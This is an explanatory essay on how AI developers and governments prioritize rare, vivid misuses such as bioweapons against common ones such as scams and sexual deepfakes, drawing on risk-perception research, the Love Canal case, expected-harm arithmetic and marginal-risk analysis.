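# Vivid Threats and Common Harms: How AI Misuses Are Prioritized

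## The choice among AI misuses

A person or group misuses AI by using it with intent to harm, or in a way that breaks the law or the provider's rules. Examples include a fraudster cloning a stranger's voice, a teenager turning a classmate's photograph into a nude image, and a hacker having a chatbot write malicious code. Most of the systems that make this easier are general-purpose ones that also draft letters and summarize articles. Many researchers and officials fear that these systems could also help someone build a biological weapon.

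Nobody can study or guard against every misuse equally. AI companies have limited staff, and legislatures have limited time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey of AI risks, says that trade-offs are unavoidable because resources and public attention are scarce. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) start from the same point in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, citing guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that says organizations must triage.

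Some AI misuses are vivid threats that have rarely or never occurred, while others happen every day and seldom make the news. Critics of current priorities suspect that the vivid threats draw attention that the frequent harms need. Defenders answer that a threat without precedent can still be the most dangerous one.

Scams are a common misuse of AI. A scammer asks a chatbot for a text that sounds like it came from a bank, or uses a voice generator to imitate a relative in trouble. Each attempt costs almost nothing, and although most people ignore it, a few pay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which ordinary people sent small sums to a supposed loved one, and others in which executives authorized transfers of millions.

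Helping someone make a biological weapon would be a rare and severe misuse. A person without the necessary training might ask an AI system which pathogen to use, how to grow it, and why the last attempt failed. Very few people would want to do this, and most of them would probably fail even with this help, for example because they lack equipment, but a single success could kill a great many people.

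### What the terms mean

Writers on AI use the word "misuse" in two senses. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies it both to deliberate attacks, such as tricking a model past its safety filters to obtain malicious code, and to innocent reliance on a faulty answer, such as following a chatbot's wrong medical advice. But a user who follows bad advice has not intended harm or broken a rule. A more accurate model is the remedy for bad advice, while defenses against attacks must account for opponents who adapt.

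Bengio and colleagues define AI misuse as deliberately using AI to cause harm. Under a broader definition that also includes breaking the provider's rules, a company can create a new kind of misuse by rewriting its terms. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), for instance, added a section that prohibits the malicious compromise of computers, networks and infrastructure, though much of that was already a crime.

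A misuse category is a class of misuse that people treat as one unit when they write a policy, design a test or count cases. Fraud, election deception and biological weapons are typical categories, but people choose where to draw the borders. Bengio and colleagues sort malicious use into criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a single category that includes plagiarism in schools, impersonation for money, and humiliating or sexual images. Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks and weapons in the same category. These choices affect any ranking of misuses. A category that contains both cheap malware and nerve gas will look both frequent and potentially catastrophic, though perhaps no single misuse in it is both.

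Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety may classify similar cases differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares taxonomies of the two literatures. The ethics taxonomy has a category for malicious use. The safety taxonomy has one for adversarial attacks, but it lists the design of biochemical weapons under domain-specific risks, along with driving and nuclear power. Category boundaries matter even more in law because legal definitions determine obligations, which is why, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), inconsistent definitions across jurisdictions cause friction.

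A base rate is how often something happens in a defined population over a defined time, and a count means little without both. Suppose a provider finds 10,000 attempts to write scam messages in a month. Among a billion conversations, that is one in 100,000, which sounds negligible. If each attempt produced a text that the scammer sent to a thousand people, the same activity reached ten million possible victims, which sounds much more serious. Both figures are correct, but they are base rates for different things. For help with a biological weapon, the problem is instead that a short record without a successful attack is compatible with both a probability of zero and a small probability that nobody should ignore.

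Salience is how readily a threat comes to mind. A threat is more salient when it is vivid, recent, dreaded or widely reported. Because salience depends on people's attention and on news coverage, it can differ greatly from the base rate. But salience is no reason to dismiss a threat, since people are right to dread some threats.

Attention, finally, means the resources that people give to a category: tests, safeguards, staff, money, laws, papers and news coverage. These resources have no common unit. A company could employ a large team to catch fraudsters but say almost nothing about fraud in its published safety documents, while a handful of its biologists produce its most discussed tests. Counting pages might then give the opposite ranking of the company's priorities from counting salaries.

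### Who chooses

Developers make the most direct choices. Before releasing a model, they decide which dangerous abilities to test for, and afterwards they decide what to watch for and whose accounts to close. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, groups safeguards against the gravest misuses into five practices: filtering dangerous material out of training data, training the finished model further, monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, and running evaluations before release. Each practice requires people with particular skills. An expert on viruses is little help in recognizing romance scams, so the misuses developers choose to address also affect whom they hire.

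Governments choose which AI misuses to prioritize through laws and the bodies they fund. According to the World Internet Conference, the European Union bases obligations on an application's risk level, China has written separate rules on matters such as labeling AI-generated content, and Britain has set up an AI Security Institute that evaluates the most capable models. Governments also choose, less visibly, when they decide how many police officers work on online fraud.

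Researchers and their funders decide which AI misuses become measurable. Once one team has built a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, other teams can report progress on it with little extra work. A misuse without a benchmark is harder to write a paper about, so early decisions about what to measure can influence later ones. Some of the funding comes from outside AI companies and governments. For example, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues.

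The press can't deploy safeguards, but it influences which AI misuses other people hear about. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) appeared in September, days after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of serious risks. In such a case, developers issue the warning, journalists turn it into a list of threats, and legislators and voters read the list, so it is hard to say which group set the priority.

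Other fields have had this problem for decades. Reilly (1990), in *Aiming Before We Shoot*, a speech by the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), complained that the press sometimes fixed on a "pollutant of the week" regardless of its relative importance. Congress, the courts, other agencies and the public also put pressure on the agency. The speech accompanied the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), in which outside scientists reviewed an earlier exercise. In that exercise, about 75 of the agency's managers and staff had compared 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. Congress and the agency had paid most attention to the problems that the public believed to be riskiest, which were not necessarily the ones that the staff judged most serious. The staff's ranking was also a judgment, based on incomplete data, but it was the first time anyone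 at the agency had compared these problems with one another.

No single actor is responsible for dealing with all AI misuse. Saeri and colleagues separate three grounds of responsibility: who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm occur. The chatbot's developer, the telephone company and the bank can each stop a scam message at a different stage. A developer that does little about scams may be negligent, or may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the bank is better placed to stop the payment. The attention one actor gives to a misuse is therefore a poor measure of what society as a whole is doing about it.

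### Three questions that people run together

People who say that an AI misuse gets too much or too little attention may be answering any of three questions: which misuse is most frequent, which does the most expected harm, and where additional effort would help most.

Frequency is the number of cases in a population over a period. By this measure, scam messages far outrank biological weapons. But a count gives every case the same weight. Students who have a chatbot write their homework may outnumber fraudsters, yet few people would conclude that schools should get the money now spent on fighting fraud.

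Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over the possible events. A rare misuse can have a higher expected harm than a common one if the damage is large enough. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organizations to rank risks in roughly this way and then allocate effort in proportion.

Even a perfect ranking by expected harm would not settle where the next engineer or million dollars should go, because that depends on how much of the harm the extra effort would remove. The scientists' first recommendation in the EPA report was that the agency should direct its efforts to the opportunities for the greatest reduction of risk. An article on the same reforms in the Illinois Municipal Review (1990) explained that the greatest benefit depends on how feasible and costly the fixes are, as well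 as on how risky the problem is.

This rule can conflict with spending in proportion to harm. Suppose that scams do ten times the damage of some other misuse, but that scammers whom one chatbot refuses move to another. Another engineer working on scams at the first company would then prevent very little harm, while the same engineer might remove most of the smaller problem. The rule can also favor work on more common harms. If ten specialists already test a model for help with pathogens and nobody works on sexual images of real people, an eleventh specialist may well do more good working on the images.

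A person can consistently believe that scams are the most frequent misuse, that biological weapons carry the most expected harm, and that the next hire should work on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. That hiring decision was based on something other than frequency, so pointing to the number of scams doesn't refute it.

### Two ways to go wrong

Everyday misuses such as scams and sexual harassment can be neglected because they occur as many separate cases, most of them too small to make headlines, and the losses accumulate out of public view. Bengio and colleagues point out that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Those who set priorities may therefore not see how much they are overlooking. People are being hurt now, and a safeguard introduced next year will not help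 this year's victims.

People can also neglect misuses that have not happened yet. These misuses have no victims to complain and do not appear in crime statistics. If the first case is a catastrophe, the evidence comes too late. Some decisions cannot wait for evidence because they are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies if the model is later found to be dangerous.

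Policymakers choosing which AI misuses to address face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Officials who agree on the need for caution can still disagree about priorities, because some will think it cautious to deal with proven harms before speculative ones, and others to prevent irreversible harms first. Policymakers can also make both errors at once if they spend their budget on a threat that is vivid but neither frequent nor capable of great damage.

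The two errors also call for different kinds of work, so spending more on the same activity will not always correct them. The World Internet Conference sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Where harm is urgent but each incident is fairly contained, it recommends a rapid response in which platforms share reports, warn people who may be affected and help victims obtain a remedy. Where harm is urgent and could be widespread and hard to reverse, tests and restrictions have to come before release. The conference sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so two people can accept its scheme and still disagree about where a particular misuse belongs.

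### What could settle the matter

AI companies' usage data are one kind of evidence for deciding which misuses to prioritize. They record how people use the companies' models, including the misuse the companies detect and the accounts they ban. This evidence comes closest to showing how common each misuse is, but each company sees only its own service and only the misuse it detects. A scammer who runs a downloaded model at home therefore doesn't appear in any company's data.

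Incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases in which AI was involved in harm, cover many companies. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, drew on three of them and had to reconcile different definitions of an incident. Staff select the cases by hand for two of the databases, while the third groups news reports automatically and includes hazards, events that could have led to harm but did not. Allmendinger and colleagues also had to decide how to count a harmful episode and the lawsuits that follow it, and they counted them as one incident. Different rules would have produced different totals. The databases also depend heavily on news coverage, so they partly reflect the salience of a misuse, which is what one would want to check against them. Police reports and surveys of victims avoid some of this problem, but victims often cannot tell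 whether a scammer used AI.

Records of harm are of little help in assessing misuses that have not occurred, so researchers turn to evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful results. These tests can establish what a model is able to do, but not whether anyone with bad intentions will ask for it or could carry out the instructions. Researchers try to estimate this through expert surveys and forecasts, which rely on the judgment of people who can be swayed by vivid examples like anyone else. Psychological experiments can measure how strong that influence is, but showing that it has distorted a particular company's decisions requires further evidence.

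The harm a safeguard has prevented is the hardest thing to learn from any of these sources. If few people obtain dangerous help from a model after its developer has spent heavily on stopping them, the spending may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start. Telling these apart requires knowing what would have happened without the safeguard.

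## How vivid cases shape judgments of risk

People seldom have statistics at hand when they judge how common a danger is, so they rely on examples they can remember or imagine. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic, in which people estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. For instance, someone may estimate a town's divorce rate by recalling divorced acquaintances. The shortcut usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But fame and drama also make things easier to recall, which can distort the estimate.

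In one of their ten studies, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with a given letter are easier to think of, and 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters. In another study, people heard a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. When asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

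The letter study is weaker evidence than it looks. By the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five test letters came from those eight. A participant who knew that most consonants are more common in first place could have got every letter wrong without thinking of any words. The study of names avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether people judged by how easily they recalled the names or by how many they recalled, since a separate group recalled about 12 of the famous names and 8 of the others.

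Tversky and Kahneman conjectured, without testing it in an experiment, that when people can recall no past instances of an event, they imagine a story leading to it and judge the event probable if the story is compelling. A film about an accidental nuclear war could therefore make such a war seem likelier for a while. The availability heuristic can also lead people to ignore a catastrophe without precedent if no plausible story comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about.

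### Estimates of causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for similar errors in judgments of real dangers. They had 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, compare pairs of causes of death from a list of 41. Participants generally picked the more common cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but most were wrong about some pairs. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought it killed more. Most students believed that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

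In another experiment, students estimated the yearly number of deaths directly. The researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers).

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by the group told about motor vehicles | Estimate by the group told about electrocution |
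| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |
| All diseases | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Compared with other causes of similar frequency, their estimates were also too high for accidents, floods, tornadoes, pregnancy and cancer, and too low for diabetes, heart disease, tuberculosis, asthma and smallpox vaccination. Lichtenstein and colleagues described most of the underestimated causes as undramatic "quiet killers." The students also underestimated lightning, which does not fit that description.

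The researchers listed homicide among the overestimated causes of death, but both groups put it at less than half the real figure. Their estimates were high only compared with their estimates for other causes that killed about as many people. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people think murder is more common than it is.

Warning people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 29 students that publicity and ease of imagining can distort such judgments, then asked them to improve on earlier participants' answers to pairs that those participants had badly misjudged. About 54% of the students' answers were closer to the truth than the earlier answers, compared with 52% in a group given no warning.

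Later researchers qualified these findings. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various causes were, using four formally equivalent versions of the question. People ranked the causes in much the same order each time, fairly close to the order in public health statistics, but their absolute estimates varied enormously with the form of the question. People may therefore know fairly well which danger is greater without being able to estimate its size. Hakes, an economist at Clemson University, described reanalyses that took account of how many years of life each cause takes and how common it is in the respondent's own age group. Both factors strongly influenced people's beliefs, so a student who thinks first of car crashes may have a reasonable picture of what kills students.

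### News coverage of deaths

Lichtenstein and colleagues also went through 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. It reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported 36 tornado deaths and no deaths from diabetes, which killed over 400 times as many Americans. How often a cause appeared in the paper helped predict whether students would overestimate how many people it killed. But this correlation doesn't show that the coverage caused their errors, because editors may print more about murders that readers already find gripping.

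Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the same researchers, studied newspaper coverage further in 1979. They counted about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long, according to a passage quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, a page on a link-sharing site. According to the same passage, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, but the ratio is about 92 based on the official death rates used in the 1978 study.

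Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News* compared deaths from 14 risks with articles from several major US publishers between 1999 and 2020, and found that the pattern has lasted, with sensational risks getting far more coverage than chronic illnesses. Newspapers have no duty to cover risks in proportion to deaths, because their job is to report what is new, which most deaths from heart disease are not. But readers and officials misjudge risks when they treat the number of stories as a measure of the danger.

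### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities, such as how new they were and whether those exposed had a choice. The ratings fell largely along two dimensions. Slovic called one dread, which was high for hazards that people cannot control, that could kill many at once, or that threaten people who gain nothing from them. The other, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

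Experts' ratings of risk followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than lay people's did. Experts rated nuclear power far lower than lay people did, and surgery, swimming and X-rays higher. Wrong estimates of deaths did not fully explain the lay ratings. Lay participants expected few deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year but still rated it as very risky, partly because they could imagine a disastrous year.

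Several of the features that make people dread a risk are good reasons for concern. A disaster that kills a thousand people in one city in one day may also overwhelm the hospitals, while a thousand deaths spread across a country would not. Irreversible harm removes the chance to learn from a mistake. Many people also think it is worse to expose others to a danger without their consent than to accept the same danger oneself. Giving these features extra weight is a moral judgment that cannot be disproved by counting yearly deaths.

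Harms short of catastrophe can also have these features. A teenager whose classmates use AI to make a nude image of her did not consent to it and may never be able to get every copy deleted. Dread is also a poor guide to probability. People can be right that an attack with an engineered virus would be terrible and still badly misjudge how likely it is.

### Neglecting probability

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that people who feel strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to its likelihood. The availability heuristic distorts people's estimates of probability, but probability neglect can occur even when they know the probability, because it has too little effect on what they do. Sunstein gives the example of travelers who avoid flying after a crash while admitting that the risk is exceedingly small.

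The experimental evidence concerns electric shocks and arsenic in drinking water. When researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic causes, people offered to pay about as much to eliminate a risk as to eliminate one ten times as large. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may value removing two dreadful risks almost equally even when one is at least 20 times as likely as the other.

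Sunstein acknowledged that large differences in probability often affect behavior, and that people consider the odds more when they can see what they must give up for a precaution. In one study he cites, frequent travelers were less willing than others to spend money or waiting time to reduce the small risk of an airplane disaster. He also granted that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard, and that planning for the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. This last point matters for AI misuses without precedent, whose probabilities are in dispute.

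After September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying. In a 2004 paper, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate how many people died because they drove instead. He compared fatal crashes on US roads in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years, and attributed the excess to people who were afraid to fly. He concluded that their deaths outnumbered those of the passengers on the four hijacked planes. His explanation is plausible, but crash statistics do not record why people drove, and some travelers may have wanted to avoid the new delays at airports. It was also not foolish to think that flying had become more dangerous, since nobody knew that autumn whether more hijackings would follow. Even so, the case shows that a precaution against a vivid danger can expose people to a familiar one.

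### How a local scare became a federal law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explained how individual judgments can add up to a public demand for government action. In an availability cascade, people repeat a belief they have heard from others, and it seems more plausible the more often it comes up. Some people repeat it because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others have doubts but go along to win approval or avoid criticism. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this process can start it deliberately.

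The main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. After heavy rains made the old canal overflow in 1976, the local press reported that residents feared for their health. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in some basements, but the EPA said in early 1978 that these levels were not at all threatening.

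The fear then spread through repetition. Lois Gibbs, a resident who had read the frightening stories in the local newspaper, went door to door with a petition and later appeared on national television. Her group once planned to take coffins to the state capitol, which she described as a way to stay in the news. In August 1978, the state health commissioner and President Carter declared emergencies within days of each other.

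Social pressure discouraged people from expressing doubts. Scientists soon began to suggest that people were exaggerating the danger, and some officials toned down their statements. But when new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and other illness, anyone who questioned the findings risked being accused of helping with a cover-up. Other researchers discredited those studies two years later.

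By then Congress had passed the Superfund law of 1980, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. The EPA had been working on such a law before the publicity began, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. They wrote that, as of 1999, nobody had proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

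They chose this case because they thought the fear unfounded, and they admitted with some humor that by telling a dramatic story about the availability heuristic, they were exploiting the reader's reliance on it. They also cite the struggle for black civil rights as a movement that involved such cascades, and say that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. So finding a cascade behind a policy, as one might with policies prompted by alarm about election deepfakes, does not show that the policy is wrong.

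### What the EPA's own staff thought

*Unfinished Business*, the EPA staff's 1987 ranking of environmental problems, shows what may happen after such a law has passed. The agency was devoting much of its effort to hazardous waste sites, though its staff judged their risk to be medium or low compared with other problems. It devoted little effort to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the staff ranked high in risk. Kuran and Sunstein report that Americans, unlike the EPA staff, ranked waste sites first among environmental problems, above pesticides and the thinning of the ozone layer.

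This is better evidence about institutions than any experiment with students, because it compares real priorities with the judgment of people who knew the subject. But the ranking covered only the risk left under existing controls, so some waste sites may have ranked low because the agency had already spent money on them. In that case, the low ranking was partly a result of the spending and doesn't prove that the spending was a mistake. The agency also had to carry out the laws Congress had passed, whatever its staff thought of them.

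### Looking for bias in an AI priority

None of these studies tested how AI companies or governments choose which misuses to address. The students who overestimated tornado deaths were answering questions outside their expertise, in a few minutes and with nothing at stake. A biologist who tests whether an AI model can help with pathogens has specialist knowledge and can look at the results. That biologist may still be biased, but neither the experiments nor the fact that biological weapons are frightening shows this.

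The history of a particular decision would be stronger evidence of bias. Suppose a company doubled its work on a threat after a widely watched film, with no new information about how likely or harmful the threat was, and kept up the work after tests showed little danger. It would then be reasonable to suspect bias, unless a new law or the company's special expertise explained the choice. The same test applies to people who want more attention for everyday harms. Someone whose mother lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice also has a vivid case in mind and may overestimate how common such fraud is.

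## When a rare harm should outrank a common one

Expected harm lets us compare a vivid threat with a common one without relying on how frightening either is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common safety limits across AI companies, calculates it for each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts people make in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage that a success does. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would do without AI and adds up the differences.

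In an invented example, a common fraud costs 200,000 victims $5,000 each per year, or $1 billion in total. A rare attack has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any year and would do $1 trillion in damage. Its expected harm is $2 billion a year, twice that of the fraud, although in almost every year it does no harm. If the chance is only 1 in 5,000, the expected harm falls to $200 million and the fraud ranks first. The two expected harms are equal when the chance is 1 in 1,000.

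Someone who ranks the attack first therefore only has to show that its yearly chance is above 1 in 1,000. Even that is hard, because most people would call both 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 "very unlikely." *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that AI companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a model's abilities could cause large-scale harm, and less on how likely this was. In the example, the attack is possible at either probability, so knowing that it is possible doesn't settle the ranking.

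Real estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a highly capable model that anyone can pay to use would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks, about 73% of it from ordinary crime such as phishing and cheap malware. They started from an estimate of all cybercrime losses and divided it among types of attack so that the parts matched the total. Because they call the large share of ordinary crime a modeling choice, it gives only limited support for working on common harms. They gave no figure for biological attacks because they considered the evidence too thin.

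### What a clean record rules out

Even if nobody has ever carried out the attack, a few years without one hardly lower the estimate. Suppose that attacks occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), which drops to 5% when *rt* is about 3. So *t* years without an attack exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*t*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Three years without an attack exclude only rates above about one a year, and it would take about 1,500 such years to exclude a rate of one attack every 500 years.

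Three years without the harm would also give almost no reason to prefer one of the example's two figures to the other. The probability of three such years is 99.4% if the yearly chance is 1 in 500 and 99.94% if it is 1 in 5,000.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applies this reasoning to surgeons who report that none of their patients has died. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 1%. People who study AI misuse have only a few years of observations, so they can't set such a low limit on the yearly chance of a harm that hasn't happened yet.

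Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate would be a mistake. It would mean one attack a year at $1 trillion each, a thousand times the harm of the fraud. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a 1 in 5 chance of an attack next year and an expected harm of $200 billion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such defaults can backfire when people base decisions on them, and recommends using all the available information: "It is better to be candid than conservative." For an AI-assisted attack, that information includes how many groups have tried something similar, what stopped them, and whether a model could have helped.

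### What the same money would prevent

Suppose that a certain sum would prevent 10% of the fraud, but would reduce the chance of the attack by only 1%.

| Misuse (invented figures) | Expected harm per year | Share prevented | Harm prevented per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common fraud | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| Rare attack, 1 in 500 | $2 billion | 1% | $20 million |
| Rare attack, 1 in 5,000 | $0.2 billion | 1% | $2 million |

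Even if the chance of the attack is 1 in 500, the money does five times as much good when spent on preventing the fraud. Spending it on preventing the attack would be better only if that cut the chance of the attack by more than 5%.

The effectiveness of a safeguard is much easier to measure for fraud than for catastrophes. A bank can send a new warning to a random half of its customers and compare the losses in the two halves. Nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard has prevented, so researchers have to test intermediate steps, such as whether it stops skilled testers from getting the help an attacker would need. This difference can bias spending toward fraud prevention, because funding is easier to justify for a program with measured results.

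### Damage without a typical size

The example gives the attack a single damage figure, but real damage can vary enormously. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that 85% of the events in a database of cyber losses cost less than $2 million, while 0.17% cost more than $1 billion. Among 10,000 events in these proportions, the 17 largest would cost more than the 8,500 smallest combined. The average loss in the database was higher than 90% of the individual losses.

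Distributions like this have heavy tails, meaning that very large events are rare but make up much of the total. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found tails so heavy that the distributions had no finite mean. The average loss then never stabilizes as records accumulate, because eventually a new loss is big enough to shift it. An average taken from a period without very large losses will usually be too low.

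Terrorism shows the same pattern. The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist event. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack of that size should have been considered practically impossible. They excluded September 11 from a database of 13,274 deadly events from 1968 to 2007 and fitted several curves to the deadliest remaining events. From these curves, they estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that large during the period, and the result was similar when they used only data up to 1998. On one curve that fitted well, attacks at least ten times as deadly were only about 25 times as rare. An analyst in 2000 who treated the worst attack so far as the upper limit would have made the same mistake as the flood-plain residents Kates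 studied.

If no AI misuse has yet caused a catastrophe, there may be a ceiling on the damage, or the record may be too short to include one. To tell which, researchers can check whether the number of incidents falls smoothly as damage increases or stops abruptly at some level of damage. They can also look for a physical or economic limit. A fraudster can't take more than the victim owns or can borrow, and has to persuade each new victim. A contagious pathogen spreads without further work by the attacker, so past attacks with bombs and guns are a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

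### Choosing comparison cases

Every base rate depends on which cases are counted. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of forecasting the chance that a woman named Alice will die within 12 months. The forecaster can use the death rate among 65-year-old women with a history of high blood pressure, but Alice also belongs to many other groups with different death rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes.

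An analyst estimating how likely someone is to use AI in a biological attack could count all terrorist attacks, all groups that have sought biological weapons, or all trained biologists with a grievance and access to a chatbot. Each of these reference classes is defensible, but they can give very different rates. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes on a harder question, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070, and got answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

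Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reply that no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to support any such number. They grant that resemblance is a matter of degree, and the risk of misuse is easier to estimate because people have sought terrible weapons before and left records of how they failed. Those records can help in choosing a reference class. The history of failure is less reassuring if earlier groups failed because they couldn't grow a pathogen and controlled trials show that novices with AI can. It remains a good guide if they failed because the police found them or nobody would sell them materials.

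Rates also change as models improve, but the rule of three assumes they stay constant. Anterola and colleagues report tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released that April, completed 2 and 6 out of 10. A real company may have defenses that the simulation lacks, so these figures don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. But an estimate of the danger based on incidents in 2025 would reflect what people did with much weaker tools.

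Running the same test on each new model, with the same computing budget, shows whether their ability is rising. Police reports and insurance claims can then show whether crime rises with it. If models improve sharply but successful attacks do not increase, something other than model ability is limiting them. Few people may want to attack, or defenders may be using the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

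### When few cases may mean good safeguards

A low number of cases may also reflect good safeguards rather than a small danger. People often call this the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in 1981 for a different idea, that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk because there are so many of them.

Researchers can test whether safeguards explain a low number of AI misuse cases by studying what would happen without them. Developers can switch off a model's filters and see what help it gives. They can also check whether any blocked requests came from people who seemed capable of carrying out an attack. When one company introduces a safeguard and its competitors do not, researchers can compare misuse of the different services before and after, though some offenders will have switched services.

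Models with downloadable weights are not ideal for such a comparison, even though users can strip out the safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or detect patterns of abuse.

The paradox can also become an excuse, because a company that credits every quiet year to its own safeguards could justify any amount of spending. To make the claim testable, the company has to say in advance what it would expect to see if the danger were small. For example, it might expect a model without safeguards to give expert testers no useful help.

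### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

Some of the harm that people do with AI would have happened without it. If fraudsters in the invented example could have taken $900 million with telephones and form letters, AI accounts for $100 million of the losses. Researchers call this added harm "marginal risk." *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, largely from historical rates and case studies, and then estimating what AI adds.

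Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to models whose weights anyone can download. Their analysis has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
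5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then examined seven studies, each on a different misuse, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. The studies might still have been right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the added risk from AI in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual deepfakes. Users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop, and get around any built-in restrictions, and there were already real victims. In this comparison, a common harm outranked a more widely feared one, and no one had to assign a value to either.

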